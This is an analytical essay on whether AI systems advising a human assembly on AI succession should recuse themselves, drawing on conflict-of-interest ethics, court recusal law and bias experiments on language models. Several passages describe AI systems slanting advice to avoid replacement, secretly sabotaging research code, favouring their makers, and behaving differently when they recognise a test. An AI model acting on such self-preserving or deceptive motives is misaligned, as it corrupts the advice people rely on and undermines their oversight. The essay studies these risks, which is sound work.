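# Recusal and restricted advisory roles for AI in decisions about AI's own future

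## The decision on AI succession and the roles proposed for AI in it

AI succession means that AI systems replace humanity as the beings that mainly shape, or mainly make up, the future. If people ever decide whether that should happen, they will probably want help from AI systems, because the question is hard and the systems may by then know more than any human adviser. But those systems could gain or lose from the decision. Courts face a similar problem when a judge has a financial or family interest in a case, and their usual remedy is recusal, in which the judge withdraws from the case.

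An AI system could withdraw partly from a decision by taking a restricted advisory role, which permits specified contributions and forbids others, above all recommending and voting. It could supply what it knows, work out the consequences of each option and perhaps draft the options, but it would take no part in debating which one to adopt.

### What succession would mean

The definition covers quite different futures. Humans might die out and leave AI systems behind, or they might live on in comfort as a small minority among digital minds, with little say over what happens next.

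*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls advocates of the idea "AI successionists" and describes their view as gaining momentum. Some, such as the writer Faggella, oppose human torment and destruction but still accept that digital species may replace humanity as it now exists. A more extreme example is Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion around an AI godhead. On the other side, more than 900 people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its preamble attributes the wish to replace humanity to "an influential fringe".

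Handoff is narrower and means giving AI systems the authority to make most high-stakes decisions. People could in principle do this temporarily and then take the authority back. An irreversible handoff comes close to succession, even if every human survives.

If AI succession leaves no humans, nobody can reverse the decision. If humans remain, they can reverse it only if the AI systems let them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calls this dependence "trust-handoff" in *Types of handoff to AIs* (2026): the AI systems could do their users great harm if they chose to, and the users rely on them not to. He compares the users to the board of a nonprofit that picks the wrong chief executive and later finds it cannot dismiss them. People could also lose the ability to reverse the decision more gradually, by no longer practising the work they have handed over and losing the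 skill to resume it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handing power to AI systems only if they are willing to revise their values. That would keep policy open to change, although the change of rulers would still be final. He also worries that short-term measures against handoff lower the odds that it ever happens. If he is right, delay can also remove options, so irreversibility does not count only against succession.

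### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for such choices is to postpone them. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both promoted a "long reflection", a period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what it values.

Ord (2020) observes in *The Long Reflection*, a passage from his book *The Precipice*, that persecution and intolerance have declined over centuries but injustices remain, including those that the modern meat industry inflicts on billions of animals. MacAskill draws a similar lesson from Aristotle, who was serious about ethics and far ahead of his time on many subjects, but was convinced that slavery was justified. If Aristotle could be so wrong, present moral opinion probably contains errors just as bad, and an irreversible choice would make them permanent.

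*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea from around the web. In one, the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years devoted to working out "what is ultimately of value". The institute suggests that such a period might be warranted before an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars. AI succession fits that description at least as well, since it would also change who does the reflecting.

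MacAskill has pictured ten billion people debating these questions for ten thousand years, which he likens to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested that it might take a million years. In his account, before this long reflection begins, humanity reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero and then builds a society that can reflect while keeping as many options open as possible. His more recent *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal, which he calls "viatopia". This is a stage that society passes through, in which it is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

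*Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical essay, questions whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, or use it to discover the best future. MacAskill himself told his interviewer that events were very unlikely to go this way. Lukas Gloor, whose essay MichaelA also quotes, argues that if careful and well-meaning thinkers control the future, most of the bad outcomes have already been avoided, and that the greater danger is passing a point of no return by accident. Humanity could drift into AI succession the same way, through a series of convenient delegations. Rules about what AI advisers may say when humanity deliberates on succession would not help if that deliberation never took place.

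### Why people would want AI advice, and distrust it

The decision is difficult partly because it depends on factual questions, such as whether people could reclaim authority after ten years or how AI systems would behave once nobody could switch them off. It also raises moral questions that experts disagree about very widely.

Bentham's Bulldog gives an example from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Totalism measures a population by its total welfare, so every life worth living adds something. Critical-level theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose the most efficient way to raise total welfare is to create huge numbers of lives barely worth living. A totalist might then find that the world a critical-level theory ranks best has about 1% of the value it could have had,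 while a critical-level theorist might judge the totalist's best world to be worse than nothing. Successors able to create vast numbers of digital minds would have to act on some answer, and philosophers who have spent their careers on the question still disagree.

Another of Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for wanting AI judgement is that, if technology moves very fast, some decisions may have to be made sooner than any human committee can make them.

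People distrust AI advice on succession because an AI system that expected to be among the successors, or that cared about AI systems in general, would have a reason to bias its advice. A system capable enough to be useful on these questions could do so without anyone noticing. Human advisers are not neutral either, since they belong to the species that might be replaced. MacAskill makes a related point by imagining a society of a few hundred years ago asking "what do we want?", where "we" meant white men. If AI systems turn out to matter morally, a decision that shuts them out entirely could repeat that mistake. So the case for restricting AI advice needs a more specific reason than AI systems having a stake in the decision.

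### The assembly and five kinds of contribution

Suppose that a human body, the assembly, has both the legal right and the practical power to settle the matter. It has three options.

- Delay (D): AI systems receive no new authority, and the assembly returns to the question later.
- Limited transfer (L): AI systems receive the final say in certain named fields for a fixed term, and the assembly can end the arrangement early.
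- Full succession (S): AI systems take over for good.

After D, both L and S remain possible. After L, the assembly can go back to D or on to S, provided that people can still run whatever they handed over. After S, no human body has the choice any more. An assembly that is unsure of its values therefore has some reason to prefer D, though waiting has drawbacks. Kokotajlo imagines an arms race on the brink of world war, in which people might reasonably conclude that putting AI systems in charge is the least bad option left.

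The assembly can consult very capable AI systems, but its members do not know whether those systems want S. The systems could contribute in the five ways listed below. Each entry ends with a sentence an AI system might say to the assembly, and the figures are invented.

- Supplying facts is stating what is or was the case, in terms that a person with no view on succession could check. "In last year's trial, the AI systems running the port overruled its human managers 212 times."
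- Modelling consequences is forecasting what would follow from an option, on stated assumptions. "If you choose L for ten years, I put the chance that people could still run the power grid unaided at about 60%."
- Drafting options is writing possible decisions for the assembly to amend, adopt or throw out. "Here are three versions of L, which differ in who can end the transfer and how quickly."
- Advocating is recommending an option or pressing for it, whether or not a member has asked for an opinion. "You should choose L, because each year of delay will cost more lives than the transfer puts at risk."
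- Voting is having a formal share in the result, so that the AI system's choice counts in the tally. "I vote for S."

The restricted advisory role usually allows an AI to provide facts, models and drafts but not to advocate or vote. This sorts contributions by form, which is a poor guide to their influence. In an assembly of 300 people, one extra vote decides the outcome only when the rest are evenly split, but a forecast that all 300 believe could affect how each of them votes.

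### From exclusion to handoff

How much AI systems should participate in the debate over succession is a separate question from whether succession would be good. A convinced successionist could still want AI systems kept out of the debate so that humans choose freely, and a firm opponent might want to hear the AI systems' best arguments before rejecting them. The main positions on participation can be ordered by how much they allow.

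| Position | Facts, models, drafts | Advocacy | Vote | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exclusion | No | No | No | Humans |
| Restricted advice | Yes | No | No | Humans |
| Full advice | Yes | Yes | No | Humans |
| Vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Humans and AI systems together |
| Handoff | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI systems, on most high-stakes matters |

No one clearly argues that AI should be excluded from the decision entirely. The most likely candidate is the "No AI Personhood" principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which rejects legal personhood for AI systems and opposes designing systems that would deserve it. The principle has some bearing on whether AI could vote, since voters normally have legal standing, but none on whether it could advise, because a system can supply a forecast without being a legal person. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital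 Minds*, a critical forum post whose title names the nonprofit behind the declaration, interprets the principle as mainly about liability and not creating sentient AI, though its author concedes that this is a guess because the drafters deliberated in private.

Other parts of the declaration suggest that AI need not be excluded. One principle leaves it to humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would make little sense if delegation were ruled out. Another expects AI systems that work in law, finance or medicine to disclose conflicts of interest, as human professionals must. The closest the declaration comes to recusal is its opposition to undue influence by AI companies over the rules that govern them, but that principle binds the companies and leaves the role of their systems open. In a poll published alongside it, 80% of 1,004 likely American voters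 preferred humans in charge with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated AI. That preference is compatible with every position in the table that leaves the decision to humans.

MacAskill favours letting AI systems advise fully but not vote. In the Future of Life Institute interview he proposed that AI systems do moral philosophy, give people arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for them to learn from, while humans still judge what is right and wrong. Giving arguments on a moral question is effectively advocacy, so he would allow AI systems more than a restricted role does. He also left open the possibility of humans gradually handing decisions to AI systems, perhaps over a very long time, but he called it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to "figure out what's right and then do that".

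Bentham's Bulldog is the clearest supporter of giving AI systems a vote, and also of handoff. He wants AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions because they could be wiser and more virtuous than people, and one route he favours is giving them political rights. If each digital mind had a vote, handoff would follow once digital minds far outnumbered humans. With nine digital minds to every human, humans would cast a tenth of the votes, and he cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that digital minds could outnumber humans a quadrillion to one. He would first require AI systems to have shown that they are not scheming and that they can do good philosophy. He also wants a period before the full transfer in which humans make high-stakes decisions "mostly in consultation with AI", so his view includes an advisory stage, if only as a test.

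Handoff can also happen without a vote. Kokotajlo uses the term "decision-handoff" for cases where a human formally approves every step but in practice accepts whatever the AI system recommends. His example comes from AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which an American oversight committee stops objecting to its AI system because each past objection ended with the system patiently explaining why the committee was wrong. One reader of his post suggested adding "epistemic handoff", for a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on an AI system's briefings. A restricted role would forbid the recommendations made to the committee, but it might not prevent the president's case, because the briefings might never include a recommendation.

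Of the positions on AI's role, restricted advice has the thinnest literature. There appears to be no published scheme for how AI systems should recuse themselves from a decision on succession, or for what they could still contribute. There are only partial proposals made for other purposes. The blog post *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?* has the closest title, but it is about job interviews. It objects that a single system asks the questions, interprets the answers, scores the candidate on criteria the candidate never sees and recommends an outcome, and it argues that the remedy depends more on the structure of the process than on better reviewers. MacAskill proposes that humans keep the final judgement but does not bar AI from advocacy. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative law for rules on delegating to AI systems, but covers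 AI governance in general. The bar on recommending and voting has to come from older institutions, namely courts and the expert panels that hear advisers with a financial stake, and none of them designed their rules for an adviser that might succeed humanity.

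## What makes an AI system an interested party

Courts and expert panels restrict advisers who have a conflict of interest, so their rules are relevant to AI advisers only if an AI system can have one. Someone has a conflict of interest when they have a stake in a decision and others rely on their judgement in making it. A shareholder in a building firm is an interested party when the firm bids for a city contract, because she gains if it wins. She has a conflict of interest only if she also sits on the panel that awards the contract, because the city then relies on her judgement.

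### What a conflict of interest is

Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, wrote about medicine in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). *Conflict of Interest*, a US National Academies report on medicine, drew on his work for a definition that covers professional actions as well as judgements.

Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances "reasonably believed to create a substantial risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement of a primary interest. The primary interest is the purpose of the activity, such as patients' welfare or the quality of research. For an adviser to the assembly, the primary interest would be helping members choose well between delay, limited transfer and full succession. The secondary interest is usually money, but Thompson also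 lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to family, friends, students and colleagues. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and compare, though it may be no more corrupting than the other interests. Most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one.

On this definition, a doctor with shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest for as long as she holds them, even if every prescription she writes is the right one. The definition also requires that the belief that there is a risk rest on past experience of similar cases. Nobody has ever had to decide on AI succession, so the relevant experience has to come from how people behave when they have a stake, and from how AI systems behave on smaller questions.

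In *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, the philosopher Michael Davis says that a conflict of interest exists when someone who is supposed to exercise judgement on another's behalf has "some special connection, commitment, or other interest" that makes him less likely to judge correctly. His example is an invented state board that licenses engineers. A professional society offers to pay for the board to meet at a resort, at a cost of perhaps $500 a member. Davis thinks that even this could create a conflict, because the members may later view the society more favourably than the facts justify.

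Thompson and Davis disagree about whether a conflict of interest can be merely apparent. Davis thinks it can, and that people can dispel the appearance by showing that they lack the interest or that it has no reason to affect their judgement. Thompson rejects the distinction because outsiders can never see a decision-maker's motives, so every conflict depends on how things reasonably look to them. On Davis's account, an AI developer could clear its system by showing that the system has no relevant goal, while Thompson's account would also require the evidence to be public, so that a reasonable outsider no longer had grounds to see a risk. The two accounts might have much the same effect in practice, since the assembly could hardly accept a developer's private assurance. In *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment* (2019), Schwab considers a clear definition still elusive and proposes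 another that builds on Davis's.

Both accounts distinguish a conflict of interest from what it may lead to. Suppose an AI adviser tells the assembly there is a 60% chance that people could still run the power grid unaided after ten years of L.

- If the adviser's forecasts about automation always come out too rosy, because it learned from too many success stories, that is bias. It would be there even if the adviser had nothing to gain.
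- If the assembly has openly appointed the system to argue for S, the system is a partisan. Nobody relies on it for impartial judgement, so the role creates no conflict as long as everyone knows about it.
- If the adviser had worked out 40% and reported 60%, that is misconduct. Thompson calls actual distortion by a secondary interest "the victory of the wrong interest" and treats it as a separate offence, which may involve dishonesty or abuse of power.
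- If the adviser stands to gain from L, it may have a conflict of interest before it gives any figure at all, and 60% may be exactly right.

A conflict of interest can also bias people who are being honest. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied people's private beliefs as well as their public statements, and its results suggest that affiliation with an interested party easily sways judgement.

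### The argument for treating AI advisers as conflicted

The argument runs as follows.

1. Institutions treat people as having a conflict of interest because of their position, without proof that it has affected their judgement.
2. Succession would change the standing, number or continuation of AI systems like the adviser.
3. An AI adviser with that kind of stake is in much the same position as a person with one.
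4. So the assembly should treat an AI adviser as having a conflict of interest.

People often leave out the comparison between AI systems and persons, although most of the objections concern it.

Thompson gives two reasons for judging conflicts of interest by position rather than motive. A thorough inquiry into how much each interest influenced a decision would invade people's privacy and distract many of them from more important work. It would also usually fail, because outsiders cannot see motives and decision-makers are not always aware of their own.

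An AI system's motives are less private than a person's, because its developer can run it thousands of times on slightly different questions, which no ethics board can do with a cardiologist. But finding those motives is still difficult. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), a law professor's paper, describes the goals a system picks up in training as scattered across billions of parameters, in a form that nobody could read at the time. If developers learn to read those goals reliably, and outsiders can check the readings, the case for judging a system's interest by its position alone will be much weaker.

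Thompson argues that a doctor's interests matter even when the doctor wants a decision judged on its merits, because most of the people affected cannot assess the decision, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The same argument applies to an adviser who asks the assembly to judge the advice and ignore who gave it. The assembly could not undo full succession, so any such assessment would come too late. Thompson adds that people may not trust even sound decisions if those making them have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the assembly would need the public to accept its choice.

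### What succession would change for AI systems

Full succession by definition changes the standing of AI systems, because it gives them authority that humans now have. It would probably also increase their number, because nobody else could limit how many ran. It would also affect whether they continue to run, which their developers now decide. Limited transfer has some of these effects on a smaller scale. For example, a system that runs the ports for a fixed term is harder to retire during that term.

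Humans would also have a large stake in succession. If that were enough to create a conflict of interest, every member of the assembly and every human adviser would have one.

We can resolve this by asking whose interests the assembly exists to serve. A member who votes for D because she does not want AI systems to rule her grandchildren is concerned with what the assembly has to protect, so her concern belongs to the primary interest. A member who owns a large part of an AI company has a further interest that most people do not share, which is the kind Davis means by "special".

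An AI system's stake is harder to classify. If the assembly decides only on behalf of humans, the stake is a secondary interest. If AI systems matter morally and the assembly ought to consider their welfare, an adviser that cares about AI welfare cares about part of the primary interest. Thompson distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts between primary interests, such as a research subject's welfare and the completion of the study. The latter are ordinary ethical dilemmas in which neither side has priority in advance. He also admits that people may disagree about what the primary interest is. The assembly would have to settle that itself, and an AI adviser should probably not do so on its behalf.

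Even an assembly that counted AI welfare would have reason to worry about an AI adviser's own stake in the decision. A particular system might gain if the successor systems were copies of itself, or if its own developer built them. Neither gain is part of what is good for AI systems in general, so both are secondary interests, whether or not the assembly is deciding on behalf of AI systems. The reason for restricting AI advice is therefore that the assembly relies on the judgement of an adviser that may have a special interest in the answer.

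### Whether a system without wants can have an interest

All the interests on Thompson's list are things that people want. If a language model only produces likely text and wants nothing, it is hard to see how it could have a secondary interest.

In a footnote, Salib says readers can take his references to AI systems' reasons, fears and goals as metaphors, because his argument needs only systems that act as if they had them. The assembly can treat a system as an interested party on the same basis. A chess program wants nothing in the ordinary sense, but it picks moves that help it win, so it should not choose its opponent's moves.

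The reply works only for systems that behave as though they had goals that bear on succession. David Manheim, who thinks AI systems should decline to help build more capable ones, concedes in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* that current systems lack agency and have limited autonomy. He expects this to change because companies want systems that can direct their own research. So the objection may succeed for only some advisers, and the assembly could not tell which ones from how fluently they talked.

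An AI system with no wants of its own can still serve someone else's interests. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a paper on what developers owe the long-term users of AI assistants, Lange (2026) argues that developers have a conflict of interest because they often profit when users stay engaged and also control the training, persona and memory that shape what the assistant tells users. On his account, the conflict exists whether or not any user is harmed. He compares the developer to a trustee who breaches her duty by investing trust money in a venture from which she profits personally, even if the venture succeeds.

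Lange also explains why this kind of conflict is hard to remove from a commercial AI assistant. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a firm can change how it pays her without changing her judgement. With an AI assistant, engagement may be part of what the developer trained the system to achieve, and current methods struggle to separate it from the rest.

He does not discuss succession, but his point applies to it too. A developer whose systems would become the successors has more to gain from S than from any advertising contract, and that developer shapes the adviser's answers. The assembly could use a system that had no preferences of its own and still get advice biased towards the company that built it.

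If an AI system has no wants and its developer has no stake in the decision, there is no conflict of interest. The system's advice could still be biased, but the remedy would then be to measure and correct the error, and there would be less reason to stop the system from recommending an option.

### Which way the interest points

People who worry about AI advice on succession usually assume that the advice would favor succession. Salib and Manheim give reasons to doubt that.

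Most accounts of AI risk assume that a capable system would improve itself, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that a system able to do so would often have good reason not to, because an improved AI system threatens the original in the same way that it threatens people. He imagines a system that makes paper clips and considers building a better system.

If an AI that makes paper clips builds a new system with a different goal, such as collecting steel, the new system may dismantle it for the metal. Giving the new system the same goal does not help if each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, because the two then compete for materials. Even if both learn from the same score, they may come to value different things. The older system, which earned its rewards by bending metal, may value bending for its own sake, while the newer one may find that casting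 is quicker and value that instead. By the older system's values, the new one is then a dangerous failure.

Researchers have seen systems learn the wrong goal in a similar way. Salib describes one that earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn more rewards. When researchers tested it with more keys than chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

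Salib thinks AI systems will probably recognise the danger of successors before they can improve themselves, and will learn to make successors share their goals only later. He therefore expects progress to level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", though he notes that humans might push past that point.

Manheim makes a similar case, addressed largely to near-future AI systems. He argues that a model that helps build its successors guarantees its own replacement, and he expects the developer to discard the old model unless users complain. If he is right, an adviser might lean towards D to stay in use.

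Neither Salib nor Manheim claims that every AI system would oppose its successors. Salib accepts that a system might gladly be replaced by one that perfectly shared its highest priorities. Manheim says that a model might regard its successors as a good proxy for its own values, or might welcome the end of human control even if it no longer existed by then. He thinks such a model would usually be mistaken, because an uncontrolled race would be almost as bad for AI systems as for people.

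An AI system can fear its successors without deferring to humans. Salib suggests that AI systems might secretly sabotage human research, for example by adding bugs to the researchers' code, to prevent more capable systems from being built. An AI adviser with that motive might recommend a version of L that put it in charge of AI research.

Which way the adviser leans therefore depends on what its behaviour favours and on who the successors would be.

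| What the adviser's behaviour favours | Successors are copies of the adviser | Successors are new, more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Its own continued operation | Towards S | Against S |
| Its own goals, whoever pursues them | Towards S | Towards S only if they share those goals |
| Its developer's success | Towards S | Towards S only if the same developer builds them |
| AI systems in general | Towards S | Towards S |

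An interest in any of these directions could distort advice, so Salib and Manheim's argument does not remove the conflict, and it makes the conflict harder to handle. Buyers know what a car salesman wants, so they discount his praise and take his criticism seriously. The assembly would not know what the adviser wanted, so it might give extra trust to a system that warned against succession, thinking the system was arguing against its own interest when it was trying to avoid being replaced.

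### Hard cases

Thompson judges the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship behind it is long and close, and the adviser has a lot of discretion. The possible harm is greater when the primary interest matters more and the consequences spread further, and smaller when independent reviewers can check the work. When S is among the options, the possible harm is very large whoever the adviser is, so the cases below differ mainly in how likely undue influence is.

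If the developer will shut the adviser down next month whatever the assembly decides, the adviser has no future of its own to protect, so its conflict of interest is milder. It may still have one, though. Thompson's secondary interests include helping one's students and colleagues, so a retiring professor can have a conflict over who gets her post, and a system might similarly favour later models that share its values. If S would instead cancel the shutdown, the adviser has more at stake than a model whose future is secure.

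A narrow program that predicts electricity demand from the weather has no conflict, because it has no goals that succession could advance and no representation of itself. Salib leaves such tool-like systems out of his argument, though he warns that people could use them to build more dangerous AI. The program may still be wrong, and whoever chose its data may have a conflict. Thompson considers a lab technician's conflict generally less severe than the lead scientist's, because the technician has less room for judgement. Someone operating a program that follows a published method also has little room for judgement.

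If company A's systems would be the successors, a model from rival company B has no reason to favour A and may have reason to criticise it unfairly. The assembly could ask both models and compare their answers. This would help to expose loyalty to either company, but it would not reveal a bias that both models share, such as a preference for AI systems over human institutions.

An engineer who works for an AI developer and owns shares in it has a financial conflict of interest if the company might build the successors. Being human does not remove that conflict, because everyone shares her stake in humanity's future, but most people have no stake in the company. If the assembly barred AI systems from making recommendations but allowed her to make them, it would need a reason other than conflict of interest.

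One possible reason to treat an AI system as an interested party is scale. If the three hundred members of an assembly each consulted a different human adviser, some of the advisers' prejudices would cancel out, whereas members who all consulted the same AI model would get the same slant.

### What experiments have found

Belief in a risk has to be based on experience, and researchers have begun to gather evidence by measuring whether language models favour AI or the companies that make the models.

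*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on 11 models from nine developers. In the first, each model received 100 requests for advice on investment, study, careers or start-ups, such as one for the top five investment sectors "right now". None of the requests mentioned AI. About 75% of the resulting lists included an AI option, usually in first place (its average rank was 1.23). AI appeared in nearly every list about study or start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investment. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so the researchers treat the result as a measure of prominence rather than bias. They also point out that asking for the best option at the moment may itself invite AI as an answer.

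In the second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues compared the models' salary estimates with actual pay for 2,004 jobs in American government records. They matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs of the same occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs and changed nothing else. Giving a job the AI title raised its predicted salary by about 10%. In the records, the AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more, so most of the increase had no basis in actual pay. But the swap changed the whole title, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI".

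In the third experiment, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university and college programmes had awarded in a year. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by about 28% more than those for matched programmes in neighbouring computing subjects, and by about 39% more relative to computer science alone. Because the comparison was with other computing subjects, general enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation. The 28% figure is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 46%, and the yearly results were statistically significant only for 2024. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models in both the salary and the credential experiments, but these are not 11 independent results, because the models learn from similar text.

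The models came from competing companies but shared the slant, so checking one developer's model against another's would not have removed it.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models are loyal to the companies that made them. They selected 206 news stories that reflected badly on one of seven AI companies and had 21 models from those companies discuss them. The 25 kinds of request included summarizing the story, judging whether the writer was fair and advising whether to boycott the company. Other models scored each answer for how openly and fully it dealt with the bad news.

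Finke and Casper estimated how much more favourable a company's models were to stories about that company, after allowing for the particular story, model, scorer and request. Without these adjustments, a comparison of scores would be misleading, because some stories are worse than others and some models are more favourable to every company. On their scale, zero means no favouritism, and 1 would mean that the models were always as favourable as possible to their own company and always as unfavourable as possible to the others.

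| Company | Favouritism towards its own stories |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The scores for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance, while those for the other three are statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the scoring models' five-point scale, xAI's score amounts to about six-tenths of a point and OpenAI's to about a seventh of a point. No user would notice effects of that size in a single conversation, and Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect them.

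Models may show some of this favouritism by doubting stories about their own developer. A keyword search for signs that a model suspected a story was fabricated flagged 22% of the Anthropic models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Some stories broke after a model's training data ended, which could make true news look false, but allowing for this barely changed the main results.

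The experiment does not show the cause. Finke and Casper consider three possibilities, which could all be true. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for instance by training them on its employees' writing. Or a model may protect its maker because doing so helps preserve the model. Only in this last case would the interest be the model's own. In the other two, the model would be passing on the company's interest, as Lange describes.

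The newest models were the least partial at all four companies. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behave differently when they do. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which Anthropic's models mentioned that they might be facing a test.

In one answer, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, explaining, "I have an obvious conflict of interest here". This resembles a recusal, and apparently nobody had told the model to make it. In some other answers, Anthropic's models disclosed who had made them and advised the user to be sceptical. But Opus 4.7 still favoured Anthropic slightly on average, so an assembly could not rely on a model to step aside whenever its judgement was at risk of bias.

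Other research comes closer to showing that models prefer AI systems as such. Trabelsi and colleagues cite *AI–AI bias* (2025), in which Walter Laurito and colleagues found that language models favour text written by language models. A model that ranked submissions to the assembly might therefore prefer those that AI drafted. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a survey-based study in which models expressed more positive attitudes than people do towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can).

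None of these experiments included questions about succession. A careers adviser who thinks everyone should study machine learning may be horrified at the idea of machines ruling the world, and a model's enthusiasm for AI jobs may only repeat the enthusiasm in its training data. Loyalty to a company is not loyalty to AI systems in general, and could even lead a model to oppose succession by a competitor's systems. A preference for text written by AI may be a preference for a certain style. Approving of general AI is compatible with wanting humans to stay in charge of it. The results do show that models can favour AI or their makers without being asked to, in answers that look like plain information. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a similar slant in, say, an AI system's estimate of extinction risk, but the results don't indicate its size or direction.

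A more direct test could use the title swap. Researchers could ask models to forecast the outcome of an actual transfer of authority, such as a trial in which an AI system ran a port, but tell half of them that a human agency had been in charge. They could then compare each forecast with what happened. This would work for limited transfers already tried, but there is no record of a full succession to check a forecast against.

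## Recusal in law and how far it carries over to AI

Courts, like Thompson, look at position rather than motive. They ask whether a judge's situation makes bias likely enough that someone else should hear the case, and seldom try to prove that the judge is biased.

### No one should judge their own cause

The maxim behind recusal is that no one should be judge in their own cause. Orth (2023) traces it to the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law. Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, notes that an older Roman code seems to have derived it from a rule against testifying on one's own behalf. Modern courts have dropped the rule against testifying, so a plaintiff can give evidence in her own lawsuit, though she still cannot decide it. An AI system that gave the assembly facts but had no vote would be in much the same position.

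The leading English precedent, *Bonham's Case*, dates from 1610. A college of physicians had the power to fine or imprison people who practised medicine without a licence, and Chief Justice Coke objected that this made its officers both judges and parties. The college kept part of the fines, though Vermeule thinks the money probably went into its treasury rather than to the members who imposed the fines. The maxim that no one should judge their own case has therefore long covered loyalty to an institution as well as private gain.

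Lawyers have since stretched it a long way. Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, starts with the judge who is a named party to the case, then moves outwards to judges with money at stake, judges whose relatives or friends have money at stake, and judges whose ruling would increase the power of the courts as a whole. The furthest extension covers judges who only appear to have an interest.

### The tests courts use

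A direct financial stake is the simplest ground for disqualification. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether Lord Cottenham should have been disqualified from a case in which, as Lord Chancellor, he had upheld a judgement in favour of a canal company. He owned many shares in the company. As the House of Lords (1999) later recounted, the judges held that his shares disqualified him, without asking whether a reasonable person would have thought him biased.

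American courts have applied the same idea to much smaller sums. Justice Anthony Kennedy reviewed the main cases in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), published by Justia. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and received an extra $12 a case only if he convicted them. The Court accepted that some mayors would not let $12 affect their judgement, but it struck the arrangement down because it would tempt the average person in the mayor's position. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court found enough temptation even though the mayor received nothing himself, because the fines went to the town and he was responsible for its finances.

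Some stakes in a case are too slight to disqualify a judge. In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986), a justice of the Alabama Supreme Court had cast the deciding vote to uphold damages against an insurer while he was suing an insurer in a nearly identical case. The US Supreme Court held that he should have withdrawn. His colleagues might have joined a class action against their own insurers, but the Court thought that possibility too remote to disqualify them.

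A judge with no financial interest in a case may still have to withdraw because they appear biased. According to the US Justice Department's guidance *Judicial Disqualification*, federal judges must step aside under 28 U.S.C. § 455 whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". English judges used to ask whether there was a "real danger" of bias, while Australia's High Court instead asked whether a fair-minded and informed member of the public would suspect bias. In *Porter v Magill* (2001), the House of Lords combined the two tests, asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias.

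This test assumes an informed observer, which makes it harder to apply to an AI adviser than to a judge. An outsider can learn about a judge's shareholdings and friendships. The equivalent facts about an AI system are the rewards its developer used in training, which may be unpublished, and its goals, which may be impossible to determine. An observer who knew so little could hardly rule out a possibility of bias, so on this test most AI advisers would have to withdraw from any question about succession.

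The ruling in *Caperton* was based on the probability of bias. A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his companies $50 million against the coal company Massey. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on the court that would hear it. That was more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined, and Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes. He refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

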